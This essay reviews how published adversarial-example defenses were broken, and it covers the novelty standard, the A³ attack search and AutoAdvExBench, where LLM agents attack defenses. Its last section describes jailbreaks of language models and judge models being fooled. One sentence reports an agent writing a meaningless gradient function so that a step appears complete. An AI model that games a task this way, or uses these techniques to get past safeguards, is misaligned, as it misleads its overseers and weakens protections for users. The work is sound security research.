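A figure caption in the paper gives slightly different numbers for the first method, 56.80 percent under AutoAttack and 26.42 percent under the longer version of DAWA. Against that method, the new attack typically beat AutoAttack's final result within three steps. The gradients were already usable, so giving AutoAttack more compute would not have helped. The 2019 checklist covers this case, since it includes attacking the complete defense and adapting the loss to it.

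Dummy classes were meant to avoid the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Under AutoAttack, the first and third methods seemed to do so, with almost 90 percent clean accuracy and close to 60 percent robust accuracy. Under DAWA, the trade-off reappears. These two methods have higher clean accuracy than the second but lower robust accuracy, well below the 48 percent that Pintor and colleagues measured for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

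## Should a defense be judged by how new an attack must be to break it?

The dummy-class defenses stopped AutoAttack, but an attack using a weighted sum of two familiar losses then broke them. By the standard Carlini proposed in 2020, they deserve little credit because breaking them required little that was new. The standard is mild, since Carlini writes in the same passage that published defenses need not be perfect or resist every attack. He only hopes that breaking them will take a new approach.

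This hope could be read as advice to designers to try every known attack before they publish, or as a way of grading a defense after somebody has broken it. Most arguments for the standard support using it as advice, while most objections apply to using it for grading.

### Why known attacks should fail

A conference that accepted only unbreakable defenses would publish almost none, since even the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack. In February 2020, Carlini complained that reviewers came close to demanding unbreakable defenses. They tended to reject a defense unless its designers claimed strong results in every threat model. In his view, basically any paper that made such a claim was wrong, and good papers with narrower claims were rejected. A reviewer who requires only that a defense's stated claim hold up against known attacks can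 accept these papers, because a narrower claim has to withstand fewer attacks.

The standard also leaves the work of attacking a defense to its designers, who can do it with the least effort. They already know their own code and often spend months on it. They also know about gradient masking, the usual way defenses fail. According to Carlini, the papers on the thirteen defenses of 2020 argued at length that their results did not come from it. Reviewers were in a worse position to do this work. Each of the leading machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers at the time, and few reviewers knew how to evaluate them. Carlini typically needed two and a half hours per defense, and at that rate one expert would have spent 125 to 250 hours attacking the submissions to a single conference.

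If designers have done this work properly, researchers are more likely to learn something from a later break. Every search technique relies on an assumption about the classifier. PGD, for example, assumes that the gradient at an image roughly predicts how the loss will change after a small step. When adversarial examples exist but no known technique finds them, the defense must violate an assumption behind each technique, and the attacker has to find out which assumptions. Thermometer encoding posed this kind of problem in 2018, and BPDA, the technique attackers developed in response, then worked on other defenses.

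### Forcing novelty with one line of code

Stopping a known attack can be easy to do without making the classifier more robust. Tramèr and colleagues end their study of the thirteen defenses with an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem": for any proposed attack, a designer can build a defense that stops it but still isn't robust. One example they give is a network that rounds its class scores extremely finely.

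For example, an attacker can push the score of the cat classifier with weights (2, −1, 3) from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes its answer to "truck". If the designer then rounds the final score to the nearest thousandth, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD started from the original picture stays there. But rounding can only change the label of pictures whose score was within 0.0005 of zero, so the old adversarial example still works.

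The attacker can recover the slopes by comparing scores. Raising the first coordinate by 0.01 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.52, so the slope is 0.02/0.01 = 2. The same test on the other coordinates gives −1 and 3. The designer can stop this attack with a second line, which multiplies the score by a new random number between 0.5 and 2 every time the classifier runs. The score keeps its sign, so the label stays the same and, as with the first line, the classifier is no more robust. But the measured slope for the first coordinate can now be anything from −74 to 79, so the attacker has to average over thousands of runs.

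The code for Error Correcting Codes, one of the thirteen defenses, accidentally made the gradients numerically unstable by applying the function log(exp(y)), which in theory returns y unchanged. Removing the function was enough to break the defense.

A supporter of the standard can reply that the remark is about a fixed attack. A white-box attacker can delete both lines from the cat classifier without any new technique. The standard should therefore be whether a defense withstands known techniques when an attacker adapts them to it, and one line of code is rarely enough for that.

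The detector in Turning a Weakness into a Strength uses two tests, a noise test and one that counts gradient steps. Other researchers had already proposed and broken a defense related to the noise test, but Tramèr and colleagues note that the step-counting test would have stopped that earlier attack. They broke the detector with what they call a new type of attack, so it apparently met the standard of requiring a new attack even though it had no measurable robustness.

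### Novelty depends on the attacker

It is unclear whether breaking the detector required a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues write that they could have tried a feature adversary, the known attack that had worked on a similar detector, but that they aimed to create something new. They leave the feature adversary as an exercise for the reader.

To show that a defense requires a new attack, someone would have to try every known technique, and each failure might only mean that they had applied the technique badly. The honeypot designers, for instance, had failed with the same loss function that later worked for Carlini. Before his break, their defense would have seemed to require a new attack. A defense's grade depends on who has tried to break it and how hard, so it can change years later without any change to the defense.

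Robust accuracy has the same problem, so this is no reason to reject only the novelty standard. Evaluators can also check their use of known attacks, for example by planting an adversarial example for the attack to find. If two groups find an attack separately, it was probably easy to develop from the techniques of the time. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, independently broke The Odds are Odd with an attack very similar to the one Tramèr's team used.

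Real attackers do not care whether their method is new. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defenses, states that security depends only on robustness to the strongest attack, "regardless of the methods used". A defense that only a new attack can break protects its operator at most until somebody publishes that attack. Carlini's alternating attack was new in 2020, and a year later anyone could use it as a general method.

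The best reply is that the standard measures what researchers gain from a defense, not how well it protects anyone. That is reasonable for defenses that nobody uses, and Tramèr and colleagues did not believe any deployed system relied on the thirteen they had broken. An operator who does rely on a defense should look at how much robust accuracy remains under the attack, regardless of whether the attack is new.

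### Complexity can look like strength

A defense with many parts is hard to attack even if none of them makes it robust. The generative classifier among the thirteen defenses runs three networks on ten random draws for each class, combines four terms into a score and then applies a detector. Standard attacks failed to bring its accuracy to zero, even with unreasonably large limits on perturbation size. A designer who wanted known attacks to fail could conclude from this that adding more parts would help.

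Tramèr and colleagues found that random changes to the image worked surprisingly well, reducing accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50 percent after a few thousand tries. The changes mattered little, because the classifier's random draws made it mislabel even an unaltered digit 5 to 10 percent of the time. At 5 percent, an attacker who submits the same unaltered picture 60 times has a 95 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Using more random draws would fix this but make the classifier slower. The defense's complexity had hidden this weakness, which anyone could have found by running the classifier twice on the same test set.

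The standard does eventually give this classifier a poor grade, because an attack on just one of its four terms broke it. Tramèr and colleagues also consider its complexity partly justified, since generative models are more complex than ordinary classifiers. Still, the standard favours complicated defenses until a competent attacker takes the time to study them. Designers can reduce this advantage by removing one part at a time and reporting how much robustness remains. Such a test of ME-Net showed that its classifier was somewhat robust even without the image reconstruction.

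### Who runs the known attacks?

If defenses should resist all known attacks, someone has to run those attacks, and neither designers nor attackers have much reason to. Carlini points out that designers who break their own defense have nothing to publish, because conferences do not accept negative results. He does not accuse anyone of a deliberately bad evaluation. But strong attacks take time to develop, and designers have little reason to develop them when no one requires them and the best possible outcome is a negative result.

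Outsiders also have little incentive to break a single defense. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics typically do not regard such a break as a research contribution. Published attack papers instead tend to break eight to thirteen defenses at once by identifying failure modes. One such paper, the study of obfuscated gradients, won a best paper award at ICML, according to *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018).

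Requiring attackers to break many defenses at once usefully encourages them to look for a shared cause of failure. But they may have to wait until enough similar defenses exist, and a defense that fails for its own reasons may never fit into such a study. Near-duplicate defenses also go unchecked, as they did in the study of the thirteen defenses.

The benchmark paper counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analyses found ineffective. This count does not give a failure rate, since nobody has checked all published defenses or a random sample of them. Checking a defense takes a lot of work even before any attack begins. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defenses that had public code and differed from one another, and they got only 46 to run. Most of the others failed to run because of outdated software or missing instructions. These problems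 add work for an outsider who may get no credit for a break, but they are not evidence that the defenses are weak.

A preference for new attacks also distorts the published record. Suppose that known attacks can break 90 of 100 defenses, only new attacks can break another 5, and the last 5 are robust. If attackers publish all 5 of the new breaks but only 9 of the 90 routine ones, readers see 14 breaks. About 36 percent of these required a new attack, although the true share among breakable defenses is about 5 percent. Readers also cannot tell the 81 weak defenses with no published break from the 5 robust ones. These numbers are invented, but any preference for new attacks skews the record in this direction.

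Requiring attack papers to present new attacks undermines the standard that only a new attack should be able to break a defense. If a known attack breaks a defense but nobody can publish that result, the defense can appear to need a new attack.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that machine-learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. NeurIPS published the paper in its 2025 track for position papers. Unlike journals, the largest machine-learning conferences usually cannot withdraw or correct an accepted paper that turns out to be flawed. Critics can submit a refutation as an ordinary paper, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and sometimes have ties to its authors. They acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes.

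Their alternatives to a conference paper are blogs, social media and smaller journals, which reach fewer readers or offer no independent review. One of their cases comes from research on adversarial examples, where a published critique of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features has 2 percent as many citations as the original. The gap doesn't prove that readers overlooked the critique, because they may have found it less useful, but someone who reads only the original could easily miss the dispute.

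Reviewers on the new track would ask whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. None of these criteria requires a new method, so an attacker could submit a break that uses plain gradient descent. But reviewers would judge significance by how influential the criticized work is and how much the critique changes the field's understanding. A routine break of a little-known defense would do badly on both, so most unchecked defenses would probably remain unchecked.

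The proposal to link each critique to the original paper may help more, since it would warn anyone about to use the defense, even if the break was predictable. It works only if the original paper makes a claim precise enough to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues recall Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method that its designers called private without defining privacy, which meant that no attack, new or old, could refute the claim.

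They also discuss the risk that a track would invite petty or hostile submissions, or refutations that are themselves wrong. Their example of a flawed refutation is the first version of the attack on Ensemble everything everywhere. They would give the original authors a role in the review to catch such errors.

In *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, the statistician Li (2025) supports the proposal and wants a similar platform for statistics. He examines the proofs in two published papers and finds serious errors in both. One proof assumes that two very long vectors must have a large inner product, but the inner product of (100, 0) and (0, 100) is 0. This counterexample is elementary, and it refutes the step as thoroughly as an ingenious one would. The result could still be true, just as the idea behind a broken defense may still have some merit.

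A later audit gives some reason to doubt that machine learning lacks room for criticism. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) used a language model to help classify 191 position papers. Of these, 143, about 75 percent, mainly proposed changes to an existing practice, while only 33 called for a new direction. A human annotator who did not see the model's labels agreed with 81 percent of them. Yang and colleagues would like conferences to invite more papers that give others something new to build on, alongside the critiques. Their count shows that there is room for papers criticizing how a field evaluates its models, but it provides little evidence about the reception of papers that test a particular defense and find it broken, which are quite different.

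The closest thing to the proposed track will open in December 2026, when the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge becomes an official NeurIPS track for the first time, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. The challenge invites researchers to test published results. Its organizers write that such studies get little reward because the field emphasizes novelty, and they welcome failures to reproduce a result. The announcement does not present the track as a response to Schaeffer and colleagues.

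The track is narrower than the one they proposed. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, it is an experiment, a separate journal must accept each paper first, and the papers will not appear in the conference proceedings. Each must concern work published since 2025 at leading machine-learning conferences and journals, which rules out breaks of the honeypot defense and Sabre. A break also differs from a failed reproduction. If the designers of a weak defense chose the wrong attacks to test it, someone who reruns those attacks may get exactly the published accuracy. The call does invite studies of whether published claims generalize, which could include stronger attacks.

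### Other ways to judge a defense

If novelty is an unreliable grade, five other measures could replace or supplement it:

- **The smallest sufficient change to a known attack.** This shows how close the designers were to finding the weakness themselves. It is hard to quantify, since a one-line change fixed the attack on Sabre, while the projection in orthogonal PGD takes only a few lines and was a new technique.
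- **The number of defenses affected.** An attack that works on many defenses probably exploits something they share. The count also depends on how many similar defenses people have published and how many of them the attackers tried.
- **An explanation of the cause.** Designers can check a new defense for a cause they understand. But attackers can be wrong about the cause, and they should test it, for instance by removing the suspected part.
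- **Survival after a repair.** If the defense falls again after its designers fix the immediate problem, the underlying idea is more likely to be at fault. Designers can keep proposing repairs indefinitely, so they should have to attack each one themselves first.
- **Remaining robustness compared with a baseline.** A defense should do better than the same network without it, or than adversarial training alone if it includes adversarial training.

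The table applies these measures, and the original one, to four of the breaks.

| | Honeypot | k-Winners-Take-All | ME-Net | Turning a Weakness into a Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technique needed? | No | No | No | Unknown, but the attackers built a new attack |
| Change to a known attack | Another weight in the usual sum of losses | Slopes estimated over larger distances | 40 gradients averaged per step | Search along a line after PGD |
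| Effect on other defenses | Follow-up attack broke three more detectors | Another of the thirteen failed for a similar reason | Averaging had already broken other randomized defenses | None reported |
| Cause explained? | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Held after a repair or variation? | Yes, random neuron selection failed too | Not tested | Yes, with another reconstruction method | Not tested |
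| Robustness left | None | 0.16%, against over 40% for adversarial training alone | 15%, or 32% against over 40% with adversarial training | None |

The honeypot entry for the cause is marked only "partly" because Carlini could not explain why the designers' version of his attack had failed. Tramèr and colleagues tried their ME-Net attack, without further changes, on a version of the defense that reconstructs images by another method. Accuracy fell to 13 percent, close to the 15 percent for the first version, so the weakness did not depend on one way of filling in the missing pixels.

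Ranking the four defenses by the novelty of the attacks that broke them would put the last one first, though it retained no robustness. ME-Net, the only one that kept substantial robustness, was broken by a technique that researchers had used against randomized defenses since 2018. Four hand-picked cases cannot show that this is typical, but they show that an attack's novelty can be a bad guide to a defense's quality. Novelty is not a reliable guide to an attack's usefulness either. Tramèr and colleagues describe their new attack as made for a single purpose and less general than the known kind of attack they used on The Odds are Odd.

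Comparison with a baseline is the most useful measure for anyone choosing a defense, and it can change the assessment of one that seems to have survived an attack. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, for example, does worse than ordinary adversarial training, though it looks fairly robust on its own. It still had 37 percent accuracy after its break, and further attack steps and restarts lowered this by only about a point.

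The gain over a baseline is hard to measure precisely, however. Let R_d and R_b be the true robust accuracies of the defended classifier and the baseline, and U_d and U_b the accuracies under the best attacks so far. Each U is an upper bound on its R, but

U_d − U_b

is not an upper bound on the true gain, R_d − R_b. It can be too high or too low, depending on which classifier the attackers have tested less thoroughly. If a better attack took another 2.9 points off Mixup Inference and none off its baseline, for example, its apparent gain of 1.4 points would become a loss of 1.5. Small gains over a well-tested baseline therefore deserve suspicion, especially when the new defense is expensive to attack.

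When a reviewer is deciding whether to accept a defense, no one has broken it yet, so the useful part of Carlini's standard is the requirement that designers adapt the known attacks to their own defense and show that they ran them competently. After a break, an operator needs to know how much more robust the defense still is than the baseline, and other designers need to know why it failed. If the attack is new, it is worth trying on other defenses, but its novelty does not count in favor of the defense it broke.

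## Can automated tools and AI agents do the routine breaking?

Testing a defense against known attacks is repetitive and earns researchers little credit, so automating it would be useful. But in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defense, which they called the key message of their study. Their evidence was that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they attacked.

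This evidence shows that a fixed attack is not enough, and AutoAttack's later failures confirm it. A program might still be able to choose a different attack for each defense. Since known techniques had been enough to break all thirteen defenses, the program would only have to select and combine existing ones.

### A program that searches for attacks

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program of this kind, called A³. They took published adaptive attacks apart and sorted the components into three groups:

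- eight attack algorithms, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, with their settings
- changes that make the network easier to attack, either removing a layer or using BPDA to approximate its gradient
- losses, including some that imitate the logits or inner activations of an ordinary image, as feature adversaries do

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the program narrows them down in stages:

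1. It runs a standard attack on many altered versions of the network, each with a different layer approximated or removed, and keeps the version on which the attack works best.
2. It tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model of the results so far suggests which settings to try next.
3. It keeps the best 16 combinations and tests them on 200 images, then keeps the best 4 and tests them on 400, and finally keeps one.
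4. It repeats the search on the images that this attack failed to alter successfully, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

An image that fools the altered network may not fool the real one, so the program checks every adversarial example on the original defense.

Yao and colleagues tested A³ on 24 defended CIFAR-10 models. Against ten of them, it found adversarial examples for 3.0 to 50.8 percent more of the images than AutoAttack did. Against the other fourteen, it was about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for some of the models.

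| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | Best attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five adversarially trained models from RobustBench | 57.14 to 62.80 | 57.16 to 62.79 | |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |
| A detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64 | 39.54 | 31.6 |

For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues removed the slope-estimating method that had broken the defense in 2020, but the program found another way to break it. For the last detector, they let the program build a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. This reduced robust accuracy to 26.87 percent, below the 31.6 percent that the detector's designers had reached with their adaptive attack and several others.

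Breaking the detector in Turning a Weakness into a Strength did not require a new attack. A³ nearly matched the 2020 result with a weak version of PGD, whose weakness helped because it did not produce the overconfident errors that the detector checks for. Even AutoAttack, which has no special handling for detectors, reduced the defense's accuracy to 6.25 percent.

On the five adversarially trained models, the search changed robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Every attack it found for these models was a variation on the same algorithm, so Yao and colleagues do not rule out that a wider choice of components would do better. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if adversarial training gives real robustness and many other defenses mainly defeat particular attacks.

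A³ automates much of the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues considered a job for experts, but it chooses from a list of existing techniques. Someone had to develop BPDA before A³ could choose it, and someone has to add each new technique to the list. In 2021, Yao and colleagues described finding truly new attacks as a creative process beyond fully automated methods.

### GPT-4 as a programmer

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), Carlini worked out how to attack AI-Guardian, a defense published at IEEE S&P that year. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code, following Carlini's instructions. The attack showed that the defense was no more robust than an undefended classifier.

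In Carlini's experiment, a person chose the attack and a language model wrote it, whereas A³ was a program that chose among components people had written. The experiment showed that a language model could save an expert time, but not that it could find the weakness in a defense by itself.

### Building a benchmark from published defenses

AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do both jobs. Each model works as an agent, meaning it can read and write files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. It receives the code of a defense and must produce adversarial images that break the defense.

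Carlini and colleagues wanted real research code rather than puzzles written for the test. They began with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years and narrowed them down:

- A simple statistical classifier selected just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial machine learning.
- GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, reduced these to 1,652 that might propose a defense.
- The researchers discarded papers without a link to public code and read through the rest, which left 211 sufficiently different defenses.
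- They managed to run the code for 46 of these papers.

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses have more than one version. They include the honeypot defense, k-Winners-Take-All, three versions of Sabre, and Ensemble everything everywhere.

The benchmark also contains 24 exercises from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote in 2020. The exercises are defenses from the literature, rewritten to be as short and clear as possible. Carlini and colleagues compare them to capture-the-flag challenges, the puzzles that security specialists use for training.

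For each defense, the agent has to submit altered versions of 1,000 images. The changes must stay within 8/255 for colour photographs and 0.3 for handwritten digits. Any method is allowed, and there is no limit on time or cost. The researchers recommend reporting the robust accuracy of every defense, but they also use a simple count. A defense counts as broken if

accuracy on the submitted images < ½ · clean accuracy

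A classifier with 90 percent clean accuracy, for example, has to fall below 45 percent.

This rule makes the score easy to check but caps it below 100 percent. The benchmark includes TRADES, AWP and MART, three variants of adversarial training. Their clean accuracies are 85 to 88 percent, so their accuracy under attack would have to fall below about 43 or 44 percent for them to count as broken. The average model on RobustBench keeps 53 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, so even an excellent attacker might fail to break these three by this rule. The best agents reduced their accuracy only to between 57 and 62 percent. The benchmark scores these failures the same as failures to break defenses with no robustness.

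### What the agents achieved

Early attempts went badly. Carlini and colleagues gave three language models each defense's paper and code and asked for an attack, but none broke any defense, even with eight attempts each. When the models could run their programs and correct errors up to 30 times, they broke a total of three real implementations. General-purpose programming agents did no better.

The researchers then built an agent that works through four steps. The list gives the number of the 51 real implementations for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, completed each step:

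1. Run the defense on an image and obtain class probabilities (31).
2. Make the whole calculation differentiable, so that it yields usable gradients (22).
3. Carry out an attack with a single gradient step (13).
4. Extend it to a working attack with many steps (11).

The agent broke 11 of the 51, or just over 21 percent. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better on the exercises, breaking 18 of the 24, but broke few of the real implementations (the March 2025 version of the paper gives both 6 and 9). Models that reason at length before answering generally did worse in this setup.

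Some agents technically completed a step without achieving its purpose. In one case, the agent had to supply a gradient for an operation that had none, and it wrote a function that returned the sum of the image's pixels. The program ran and produced a nonzero gradient, but that gradient gave no useful direction. When gradients were masked, the agent never correctly identified a remedy.

In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported better results with newer models. The table gives the percentage of defenses broken.

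| Agent | Exercises | Real implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87 | 37 |

They attribute the gap between the two columns mainly to the difficulty of real code. This is probably largely right, but the two sets also contain different defenses. The adversarially trained networks among the real implementations would be hard to break even if their code were clearer.

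All of these models have since been superseded. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the public record of the agents' work, includes no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there do not seem to be any published results for models from 2026. The 37 percent therefore shows what agents could do in mid-2025, and current agents may well break considerably more.

### Could an agent define "routine"?

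People disagree about whether a break is routine partly because some are more skilled than others. One possible standard is to call a break routine if a specified automated agent can achieve it within a specified budget. Anyone could repeat the test, and the result would not depend on which expert examined the defense.

The test would also be cheap. In early 2025, the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense and took 24 to 56 hours to work through the benchmark on a machine with one graphics processor. At $3.74 per defense, testing every defense paper submitted to a leading conference in 2020 would have cost less than $400, while Carlini would have needed several weeks to do it. The agent would also do the work even if nobody could publish the result.

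The definition needs a compute budget because an attack that fails can succeed with more computation. Yao and colleagues ran A³ twice on an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network with a perturbation limit of 4/255. When they allowed each attack at most a few seconds per image, robust accuracy was 63.56 percent. With 30 seconds, it fell to 17.70 percent. Both runs used the same components, so a break that is routine with one budget may be impossible with a smaller one. The agent's version can also change the result, so a result reported without a date and a model name would soon become hard to interpret.

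#### Published attacks

An agent may also break a defense by reproducing an attack that somebody has already published. Between them, the agents in the March 2025 tests broke 14 real implementations. At least eight of these belong to defenses with well-known breaks: three versions of Mixup Inference, two of Sabre, one of k-Winners-Take-All, and two defenses from the study of obfuscated gradients. Language models are trained on much of the public internet, so their training data may have included the attack papers and code.

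Carlini and colleagues did not consider this a major concern at the time, because success rates were low and they found that agents did not do significantly better even when given the earlier attack paper. The second reason is better evidence, but those agents often got stuck before they could use any advice about the attack. A more capable agent might be able to follow the paper.

If an agent breaks a defense by remembering a published attack, the result still shows that the defense is unsafe today, because real attackers can read the same papers. But it doesn't show that the designers should have found the weakness, since the attack may not have existed when they published. Testing that requires a defense newer than the agent's training data and an agent that can't look up later work.

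#### Messy code

Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to a defense's robustness. None of them broke any of the 16 implementations written for the old first version of the TensorFlow software library. The agents kept calling functions that this version does not have and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to run 20 of the 51 defenses in the required form, so it never got to attack them. It broke half of the 22 it made differentiable.

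The table compares the best agent in the March 2025 tests with human attackers, giving accuracy in percent. The humans did not always attack the same models as the agent, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Defense | Benchmark, no attack | Best agent | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0 | 2.0 | 0 to 0.16 |
| Sabre (one of three versions) | 99.8 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Error Correcting Codes | 89.0 | 62.9 | Under 5 |
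| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 49.1 | 36.4 | 0 |
| Honeypot | 37.7 | 37.7 | 0 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2 | 83.7 | 10.9 |

By the proposed definition, breaking any of the last four defenses was not routine for the agents of early 2025, even though known techniques can break all of them. The honeypot defense, which began this debate, would have looked like the strongest of the six, because no agent reduced its accuracy at all. But the benchmark may not contain a faithful copy of it, because its accuracy without any attack is far below the 87 percent its designers reported. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, and that breaking one in the benchmark does not prove that the original is broken.

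A definition that counted every failed attempt in a defense's favor would reward designers for using old libraries and leaving out instructions. One remedy is to count an attempt only if the agent first reproduces the defense's published clean accuracy and obtains gradients wherever they exist. Another is to require designers to submit a short, working version of the defense with their paper. This would help, since agents in the exercises were much better at attacking clear code. But shortening the code can change the defense, so designers would have to show that both versions give the same answers.

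#### Success tells more than failure

Even with clean code and a new defense, a failed attack would be less informative than a break. Its value depends on how often the agent succeeds against defenses that known methods can break. Call this share s, and suppose again that known methods can break 95 percent of new heuristic defenses. After the agent has failed, the probability that they can break this one is

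0.95 · (1 − s) / (0.95 · (1 − s) + 0.05)

With s = 0.37, the success rate of the best ensemble in 2025, the probability falls only from 95 to 92 percent. The true s was probably somewhat higher, because the 51 implementations include some robust ones. The probability would fall to 49 percent with s = 0.95 and to 16 percent with s = 0.99. The agents of 2025 could therefore show that some defenses were weak, but their failures were almost no evidence that a defense was strong. An agent has to break nearly every breakable defense before its failures can support the claim that only a new attack would work.

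For now, automated attackers are most useful as a filter before publication. Designers could run an agent on their own defense, then repair or abandon the defense if the agent breaks it. Reviewers could ask for the agent's logs. Together, these checks could catch errors such as the one-line mistakes in Sabre's code, but neither would replace an adaptive evaluation by someone who understands the defense.

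### Why language models are harder to test

Image classifiers are unusually well suited to automatic testing because a wrong label is easy to recognize, the limit on changes to the image is exact, and gradient descent is a strong attack when gradients are available. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that none of this holds for language models.

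They discuss several kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. Deciding whether such content is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. That model can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. It can also bias comparisons between defenses. If a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it may score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

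Attacks on language models also have no natural limit on the allowed inputs. For image classifiers, researchers need a limit that keeps the image recognizable, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog does not fool the classifier. But a language model is supposed to withhold certain content whatever the user writes, so any text is a legitimate attack. In some threat models, the attacker may even retrain the model. Without a common limit, two evaluations can test such different attackers that their results are hard to compare.

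Optimization is also much weaker on text. An attacker can change a pixel's colour value slightly and follow the gradient, but text consists of separate symbols with no intermediate values. The attacker also has no formula for harmfulness and has to optimize a substitute. Rando and colleagues write that human experts still find stronger attacks against language models than automated methods do. Against image classifiers, automated methods had found the stronger attacks for years.

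Carlini's standard for defenses is therefore difficult to apply to language models. When well-run PGD fails on an image classifier with usable gradients, that is at least some evidence that the classifier is robust. No comparable attack exists for language models, so the failure of known automated attacks is little evidence that a defense works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examined twelve language model defenses and found that stronger adaptive attacks could get past them.

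Rando and colleagues also present opposing views. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from simplified exercises to real security. Researchers could set artificial limits for language models too, such as a maximum number of changes to a sentence, but most have chosen not to. Another view is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs and need not give the right answer in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous information can take many forms, including a series of harmless-looking answers. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They reply that this may be true of average attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved.

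Rando and colleagues' account of optimization may already need some revision. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised new attack algorithms for language models that outperformed earlier automated methods. This goes beyond what Yao and colleagues, writing in 2021, thought automated methods could do. Better algorithms would make a failed attack more informative, but evaluators would still have to agree on what counts as success and which inputs to allow. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding study narrower problems with formal definitions, as work on image classifiers has done by limiting pixel changes.
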